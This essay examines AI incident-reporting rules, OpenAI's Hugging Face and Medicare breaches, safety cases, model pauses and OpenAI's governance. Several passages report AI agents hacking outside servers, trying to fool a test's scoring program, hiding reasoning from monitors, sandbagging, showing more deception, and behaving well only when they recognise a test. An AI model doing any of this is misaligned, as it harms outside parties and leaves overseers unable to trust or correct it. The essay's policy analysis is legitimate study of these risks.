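| To whom | NTSB | Office of Emergency Services | The state | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | Immediately | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
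| Who investigates | NTSB | No dedicated investigator; the attorney general enforces the law | No dedicated investigator; a new state office oversees the law | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Who can ground | FAA | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | European Commission |

The deadlines matter less than the definition of what a company has to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

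- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

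Only the last of these definitions can cover a near miss. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. State officials said it did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Arguably it should have met the last definition, since the agents looked for ways to fool OpenAI's scoring program during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. Still, a law that leaves officials unsure whether it covers the year's best-known AI accident is a poor way to collect warnings. NASA's system, by contrast, exists mainly to collect reports of events in which nobody was hurt.

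SB 53 also does little to make incident reports public. It exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary, which will be far less informative than an NTSB report on a single crash.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but in August asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Three days after Dreamforce, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

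New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended law requires faster reporting than California's SB 53, but it borrows much of that law's wording and so has much the same gap.

The European rules go furthest. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in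 research and development that are not yet on the market, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Investigators and people who report

No AI law in the table creates an equivalent of the NTSB. METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation for their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and had no legal power to demand more.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does have legal powers, and he opened an investigation after the attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

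A lawsuit can reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. But a prosecutor tries to establish who broke the law, and a company facing penalties has good reason to say as little as possible. The NTSB partly avoids this problem because it does not punish anyone.

AI employees also lack the kind of protection that pilots have. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Late amendments narrowed the group it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Whistleblower protection mostly helps people who report their employer's wrongdoing, while NASA's system also helps people who report their own mistakes. SB 53 would do little to encourage an engineer who wrongly dismissed an alert to admit it.

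### How long Australia waited

The Medicare breach is a useful test of these rules, because Information Age gives a detailed timeline. All dates below are Australian.

An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, after another 29 days, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

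OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The Australian public did not yet know about the breach when Altman called for transparent reporting at Dreamforce.

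| Rule | Time limit | Deadline, counting from 12 August | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No, not yet in force |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | Probably not, since it was an internal model and an Australian victim |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not, since the harm was too small |
| What OpenAI did | None | Email on 10 September | – |

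OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines, but probably none of them applied to it. Even if SB 53 had applied, the company would have had to report to an office in California, not to the government whose portal its agent had broken into.

Most of the delay came before any of these reporting deadlines would have started to run. A plane crash is hard to overlook, whereas an agent's break-in may leave traces only in logs that nobody reads. OpenAI found this one only when it searched its old records. A reporting law for AI therefore needs to require companies to look for accidents as well as report them by a deadline. Otherwise, a company that monitors its agents badly will have less to report.

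OpenAI deserves some credit, because it apparently told Services Australia about a breach that the agency had not noticed. It waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Aviation solves this problem by separating the two steps. The operator notifies the NTSB at once, and the explanation can take a year.

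Bot Mutiny also cites a Guardian report that Altman met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, earlier in September and did not mention the breach. That looks bad, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

OpenAI apologised for both the breach and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Altman did not attend the hearing, as Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The changes Kwon described included immediate incident reporting.

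In Dynamic Business's *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, the consultant Des Viranna objected that such commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had set out changes in its post eight days before the hearing, but that post came four days after the prime minister made the breach public.

### Whether AI changes too fast

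An obvious objection to copying aviation is that AI moves too quickly. The Colgan training rule took ten years, far longer than an AI model stays current. Ziosi describes a related dilemma for governments, which may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

This is a strong argument against detailed technical rules, since a regulation that specified how to build a sandbox for GPT-5.6 Sol might well be useless by the time it took effect. It is much weaker against the rest of the aviation system, which can move fast and doesn't require regulators to predict what the next aircraft will look like. Operators notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, the board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, and the FAA grounded the MAX 9 in a day.

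AI accidents should in one respect be easier to investigate than plane crashes, because an AI company can keep everything its agents wrote and did, while flight recorders capture a limited set of measurements and sounds. That advantage will shrink if models get better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, as Astra did.

Expertise is a more serious difficulty. An AI investigator would need access to unreleased models and its own staff who understand them, and governments would have to compete with the companies to hire those people. The NTSB partly solves this problem by borrowing experts from manufacturers while keeping control of the inquiry, and an AI board could do the same.

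### What aviation's record supports

The comparison with aviation supports Altman's call for open reporting well, but it supports his request for trust much less, because the agencies he credited can act without a company's consent.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that independence weakens. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. The design included software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and many pilots did not know the software existed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

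Aviation safety still depends partly on trust. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because they trust it to protect them, and AI engineers would probably need similar assurances. But the pilots are trusting an outside body with known rules, and investigators can also demand evidence when nobody volunteers it.

OpenAI's official position is closer to aviation's mandatory system than Altman's remarks on stage suggest. When California passed two laws on AI auditing in September, the company supported them and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The safety pact that the industry joined with the Trump administration in early October was voluntary, though, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. Unlike an airline reporting a crash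 to the NTSB, OpenAI could decide for itself when to tell Australia.

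## The promise that safety will set the pace

OpenAI also decides for itself how fast to build its models, and in September Altman said that safety would govern that decision. His strongest statement came in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, on 11 September, four days before Dreamforce. According to the transcript Fortune published on the day of the conference, he said OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Altman wanted the safety case to cover whether people can control and monitor the model and whether the model does what they intend.

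Altman said OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or hold back its most powerful systems until it can make that case. Shontell (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that Altman would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to stop development altogether.

Altman had been less definite on 2 September, the day before Astra's release, when he said he suspected that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. This forecast could come true without any restraint by OpenAI, because alignment problems can delay a product for ordinary business reasons. For example, an agent that hacks strangers' servers is hard to sell. His statement to Fortune, by contrast, is a rule for OpenAI's conduct, which outsiders can compare with what the company does.

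### How a safety case works

Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. A system can therefore carry some risk and still count as safe enough, but somebody has to say how much risk is acceptable.

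A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. A company that needs one has to give a positive reason for going ahead, and missing evidence counts against it, whereas a company that only tests its product can go ahead if nobody finds a serious problem.

Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that pays invoices for other businesses. With invented figures, its safety case might go like this:

1. *Claim.* The company states what is safe, for which use and to what standard. Here, the agent will make no more than one unauthorised payment per million invoices when it works in a customer's accounting software.

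2. *Argument.* The company divides the claim into parts that would together make it true. The agent very rarely attempts an unauthorised payment, and a separate monitoring system blocks 99% of the attempts it does make.

3. *Evidence.* The company supports each part. It gives the agent 20,000 test invoices, some containing a fraudster's hidden instructions, and the agent attempts no unauthorised payment. It also plants 1,000 improper payments, and the monitor blocks 990.

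4. *Reviewer.* Somebody who did not write the case looks for gaps in it.

5. *Decision.* A person with the authority to say no approves the release, narrows it, asks for more evidence or refuses. Approval covers only this model, this use and these safeguards, so a new model needs a new case.

A good reviewer would send this case back. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 20,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 150 attempts per million invoices. A monitor that blocks 99% of those would let one or two through, slightly more than the claim permits. The company needs 30,000 tests without a failure, or a better monitor.

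### Where the case can fail

The arithmetic assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. But it may notice that all the suppliers on the test invoices are fictional, and behave well only then. If it really attempts an unauthorised payment on one invoice in 1,000, that makes 1,000 attempts per million invoices, and 10 get past the monitor. If it also hides its intentions so well that the monitor blocks only 70% of attempts, 300 get through. The written safety case would be the same in both situations, because it relies on how the agent behaved in tests.

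On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that ask researchers to track whether a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

The results for Astra show how hard that is to rule out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with bait that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, attacked the bait in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Astra may well be much better aligned, but a model that recognised the bait would have got the same score, and Astra had underperformed undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* usefully distinguishes alignment from observability. Astra's better behaviour strengthens one part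 of a safety case, but its less revealing chain of thought weakens another.

Evidence can also be missing because nobody thought to look for it. Before the July breach, OpenAI's leaders could have truthfully written that its test sandboxes had no direct internet access. But if they didn't understand the agents' message board in Artifactory, their safety case could have looked complete and still been wrong.

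The reviewer may also depend on the seller. If the person checking the invoice agent works for the company and everybody is waiting for the launch, that person may be tempted to ask whether anyone has proved the agent dangerous, which puts the burden of proof back on the people who think it is.

OpenAI's guidelines contain several defences against this. Somebody from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice-president, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. The leader responsible for a run answers for its safety case in performance reviews, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents.

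Giving each reviewer a veto is a good idea. If three reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a bad case, and judged independently, they would stop seven out of eight bad cases. But these reviewers all work for OpenAI and face much the same pressure to approve, so they are likely to miss the same bad cases.

### Which decisions OpenAI's framework binds

OpenAI does not yet hold itself to full safety cases. Its September guidelines call them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledge that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. For now, OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model's outputs are graded.

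Seventeen days earlier, Altman had told Fortune that OpenAI should not train a model without a credible safety case. By then OpenAI had already restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, probably without a document that would meet its own later description of a safety case. Altman was either using the term loosely or describing a standard that OpenAI had not reached.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, then in force, sets two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

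The framework thus restricts releasing dangerous models and developing extremely dangerous ones. In July, neither rule covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never intended to release that model, and the rule about development didn't apply because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices fit the law in California and the European Union. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

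### The August pause

OpenAI's conduct in August is good evidence for Altman's promise, though the pause was short. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face breach by stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, but soon restored a restricted way of running code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

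On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The slowdown became widely known on 18 August, when Time published Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), which reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

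The two weeks were only part of the delay. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Astra came out 27 days after the warning of 7 August, but its release was probably delayed by less than that, since OpenAI was still developing the model when it gave the warning.

OpenAI published a fair amount of evidence before the launch. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In a newer test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had further safeguards for requests that got past the model. Outsiders had two days to examine this evidence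 before the release.

The safeguards also required more computing, with OpenAI estimating that monitoring added about 20% to what the monitored models needed to run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed down only days after Anthropic had insisted that Anthropic's own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

However, the training pause came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. Safety did not set the pace in June, when staff let the test continue despite an alert. The slowdown of Astra is better evidence of the promise being kept, because a test result prompted it and Astra was not involved in the breach.

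### GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 and the November post

On 28 September, OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that OpenAI had planned the release for October, and that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

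The case supports Altman's promise well. Persistence helps sell an agent, but OpenAI gave up a release because persistence also made the model harder to keep within its limits.

The timing was also convenient for OpenAI, though the company may not have chosen it, since the Wall Street Journal broke the story. OpenAI published its safety case guidelines and its apology to Australia on the same day, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The bigger weakness is that no one can tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far the model fell short.

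OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By 17 November, Epoch AI had reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that it roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model on a scale that combines many tests. Customers who had expected a new model in October waited at most about seven weeks, and OpenAI was still roughly level with the leader. To judge whether the delay had fixed the problem, outsiders would need GPT-6.1's and GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the alignment tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

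In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The post describes safeguards for research, use inside the company and use by customers. OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

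Thirty-five seconds is fast enough to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which agents took hours to spread through the company's servers. But the count starts only when somebody gives the order. The automatic stop is arguably the more important change, because it doesn't depend on an engineer recognising what an alert means.

| Delayed work | Length of delay | What OpenAI published about it |
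|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Account of new security and monitoring, 18 August |
| Largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same account, with an update on 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably less than 27 days | Test results on 1 September, safety overview at launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 by 17 November | Jain's statement, 28 September |

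### The pressure to keep going

A two-week pause is fairly cheap. Assuming the graphics processors that OpenAI used to train Astra rent for $3 an hour each, leaving 100,000 of them idle for two weeks would waste about $100 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue, reported in April as $25 billion, amounts to nearly $1 billion every two weeks. The true cost of the pause was probably lower than $100 million, because OpenAI could use many of the chips for other work.

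Falling behind would cost far more. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is $68 billion a year, more than double the annual rate Anthropic reported in April. OpenAI's growth rate was "reportedly stagnating" by early December, according to a Fortune headline.

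Rivals also kept releasing models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, the month OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes a later post by Altman, Brockman and others, in which OpenAI said that its pauses had hurt it competitively.

Spending commitments make delays harder to afford. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It owes that money whether or not its next model is ready, so it needs revenue to arrive roughly on schedule. OpenAI, which also buys computing on an enormous scale, presumably faces the same problem.

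Altman says he has reduced one source of pressure by putting off a stock market listing. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026 and that, given everything happening with safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also said OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

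Staying private probably does help, because new shareholders who had just paid for rapid growth would be quick to complain about a long pause. But the New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing until 2027. Ma says that the main consideration then was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled, and that markets were volatile. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to wait before Altman gave a safety reason, and both may be genuine.

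The postponement also gave Anthropic an advantage. Anthropic went public on 19 November, sold about $81 billion of shares and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI's listing could value it at $1 trillion. If the listing goes ahead in 2027, OpenAI will want strong sales and a competitive new model in the preceding months, when a long safety delay would hurt most.

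### Telling a safety delay from a commercial one

A model can be late because it is unsafe, unfinished, too expensive to run or badly timed for the market. A company that wants the public's trust has a reason to say the delay was for safety.

A shortage of computing capacity is the reason for pausing most likely to be confused with safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that on 11 September, with Altman considering a voluntary pause, OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A company short of chips loses less by postponing a training run, since it can use the chips to serve paying customers. The shortage can't explain the August pause, because Astra was not yet on sale. It might have made the GPT-6.1 decision easier, but there is no evidence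 that it caused that decision.

Some delays come from outside the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with customers approved one at a time. OpenAI can take credit for complying, but its compliance is little evidence of what it would do without such a request.

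The best sign that a delay is really for safety is that the company published the condition for it before knowing the result. Astra's slowdown meets this test because OpenAI had already defined Critical, and its required response, in the framework. The GPT-6.1 delay would meet it if OpenAI published the alignment score a model needs and the score this one got.

A safety delay should end only when the evidence changes, whatever rivals are doing. OpenAI tied the restart of its large run in August to new security requirements, which is the right kind of reason. GPT-6.2 came out within about eight days before or after Claude Fable 5.2. That may be a coincidence, since frontier companies release models so often, but published test scores would help show whether it was.

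It also matters whether a delay covers the company's own use of a model. A company that postpones a launch for commercial reasons can let its staff keep using the model. But if the concern is that the model might escape or attack something, internal use is dangerous too. OpenAI did restrict internal work on Astra.

Even so, a slower release schedule doesn't necessarily slow the technology. On 1 September, while customers were still waiting for Astra, OpenAI put a significantly more capable internal model to work on the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI may have had every safeguard in place, but if safety sets the pace only for the models it sells, its internal models will keep advancing while public releases slow down.

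## The strain on Altman and who else can decide at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive, or somebody he designates, the final say on a release. Trusting OpenAI to stop in time therefore means partly trusting Altman's judgement, and he has said several times that the job is a strain.

### What Altman said about the burden

At the start of the Fortune interview on 11 September, Shontell thanked Altman for his time after "a wild week of news". "They're all wild now," he replied. When she asked how he felt about the future of AI that day, he said he had had "almost a decade" to get ready and was mostly grateful that many more people were now grappling with the issues. Fortune took its headline from a more resigned remark, "You get used to anything", and said in its introduction that he opened up about "the personal strain of leading OpenAI".

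They also discussed Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran from 2014 to 2019. It owned only a small part of each company, so he could advise founders but not give them orders. "At best you can govern," he said, as opposed to rule. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he considers this a very important lesson for OpenAI, which he said was under "all kinds of crazy pressure" from people who want different things. He added, "We won't get every decision right." The comparison is limited because Altman is in charge of OpenAI, whereas at Y Combinator he had to persuade the founders who ran the companies.

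Altman has talked about the strain since at least December 2023, when he told an audience that he was "a little worn down", a few weeks after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated him. He said that people anxious about AI "need a person to project it onto", and that he would be that person for a while (Fortune, 2023). In September 2025 he told Tucker Carlson that he had not had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT came out (Fortune, 2025). At Thanksgiving 2026 he posted an unusually personal message about what keeps him from "going mad", which Stoian (2026) covered in the Romanian article *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*.

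At Davos in January 2024, the moderator, Fareed Zakaria, asked Altman what he had learned from the boardroom scandal. Altman answered that with each step towards very powerful AI, "everybody's character gets like, plus 10 crazy points", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He called his firing "a microcosm" of the rising tension, and said it was probably not the most stressful experience OpenAI would ever face.

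At Davos, Altman expected the pressure to change how people behave, whereas "You get used to anything" suggests that they adapt. Both may be true, since a person can stop noticing pressure that still affects them. The Davos answer is more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI, because in it he concluded that people should prepare more, build more resilience and spend more time thinking about the strange ways things could go wrong.

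### Why it matters for trust

These remarks don't show that Altman makes bad decisions. Many people decide well under pressure, and a chief executive who felt no strain in September 2026 would arguably be more worrying. But the FAA limits pilots' hours, and airliners have a second pilot who can take over, so that safety doesn't depend on each pilot coping. No rule limits a chief executive's hours, so it matters a great deal whether someone else at OpenAI can take over from Altman.

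Getting used to things can also be a risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA had seen rocket seals damaged on earlier flights and had come to accept it because the shuttles kept returning safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Something similar may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. An employee admitted afterwards that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Altman may well have meant only that he had got used to the pressure, not to the danger. Still, whoever decides when to stop needs to notice when a familiar problem gets worse.

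Some people already treat Altman's private life as a matter of public safety. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that many people had told him they were glad he was having a child, because he would make "better decisions for humanity as a whole". If becoming a father does change those decisions, too much depends on one man.

### Who can overrule him

OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, while Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation controls the company without a majority stake because a special class of shares gives it the right to choose the directors.

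The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to block the restructuring in return for certain conditions. Most of the powers below appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

| Who | What they may do | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoint and remove the corporation's directors; refuse a change of mission or a sale of its main assets | Two new directors; no known removal |
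| Corporation's board | Dismiss the chief executive; reject his decisions | None known since the restructuring |
| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards; halt a release | Two formal requests for delay |
| California's attorney general | Get 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission; question OpenAI's leaders regularly; go to court | Lawsuit in November over the company's security |
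| Delaware's attorney general | Get advance notice of significant governance changes | None known |

The Foundation seems to have the strongest formal powers, but its directors would mostly be overruling a board they also sit on. In September 2026 all its directors except one were also on the corporation's board, Not For Private Gain reported. The exception was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Altman is a director of both. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who are not on the corporation's board. By September, with about a month left, OpenAI had not named the second. It had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

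Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on whose interests they represent, though the corporation's own compliance chief helps provide it. The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate over a delay. Its stake in OpenAI had grown to nearly $200 billion by September, so a delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the Foundation almost $10 billion.

The corporation's board has the most direct power over Altman because it can dismiss him. On safety and security, the agreement requires the board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Altman told Shontell that disappointing investors for the sake of safety was "not a hard decision", and the board would already have a duty to make it without weighing their losses. This duty helps protect directors who stop a dangerous model, because an investor could not easily argue that they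 had wronged shareholders. But outsiders cannot tell whether the directors considered only the mission when they approved a profitable model.

### The committee that can stop a model

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Altman left in September 2024, comes closest to sharing his control. It can halt a release even when the model is within the limits in OpenAI's own rules, so it doesn't have to prove that Altman broke a rule. Kolter can also attend every meeting of the corporation's board and see any safety information the board gets.

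Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a delay. He said its questions or requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. However, OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays did it little harm.

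Its authority over models that OpenAI never releases is less clear. The agreement gives it oversight of development as well as release, and "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. That could well cover a training run or a test like the one in July, but OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security action. The strongest measure the agreement specifies is halting a release, which could not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because that model was not being released.

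The committee also can't act on a problem it doesn't know about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Unless someone reported the alert upwards, the committee would have had nothing to decide. A few full-time investigators who could read the company's incident logs directly would probably strengthen the committee more than another formal power.

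OpenAI's September decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little outsiders can tell about who stops a model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole, and Beaumont traces it to concerns that the company's researchers raised. It is a good sign if researchers can stop a launch by objecting. But Altman may have agreed with them at once, or the committee may have insisted, and we would draw very different conclusions about how much depends on him in each case.

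### What the states can do

California's agreement helps mainly by making it harder to weaken the other checks quietly. The Foundation must tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. It must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the corporation or the loss of its right to choose directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense. Senior staff of the corporation must be available to meet his office every quarter, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

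The attorney general is entitled to notice but has no veto, so if the Foundation decided to cut the committee's powers, he would have to persuade it to reconsider or go to court. The agreement also gives him no power to stop a model. Bonta's lawsuit in November shows that California is willing to act against OpenAI, but he filed it about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A lawsuit filed that late comes much too slowly to prevent an accident, though the prospect of one may make the company more careful next time.

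The Foundation keeps its control only while it holds the special shares, which it may choose to give up. Not For Private Gain therefore calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's and the committee's powers would continue after a stock market listing.

### November 2023

OpenAI's board has dismissed Altman once, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the non-profit's directors had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success "or even its survival", according to a magazine article reposted on Readwise.

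Martin Cid Magazine writes that the complaints against Altman included withholding information about safety processes and about his ownership of an OpenAI start-up fund. The directors said very little publicly to support their decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The board asked Altman the next day whether he would discuss returning. He told the Davos audience that he first refused because he was "very pissed", then changed his mind because he didn't want everything the company had built to be destroyed.

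Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, but the company has never released the full report.

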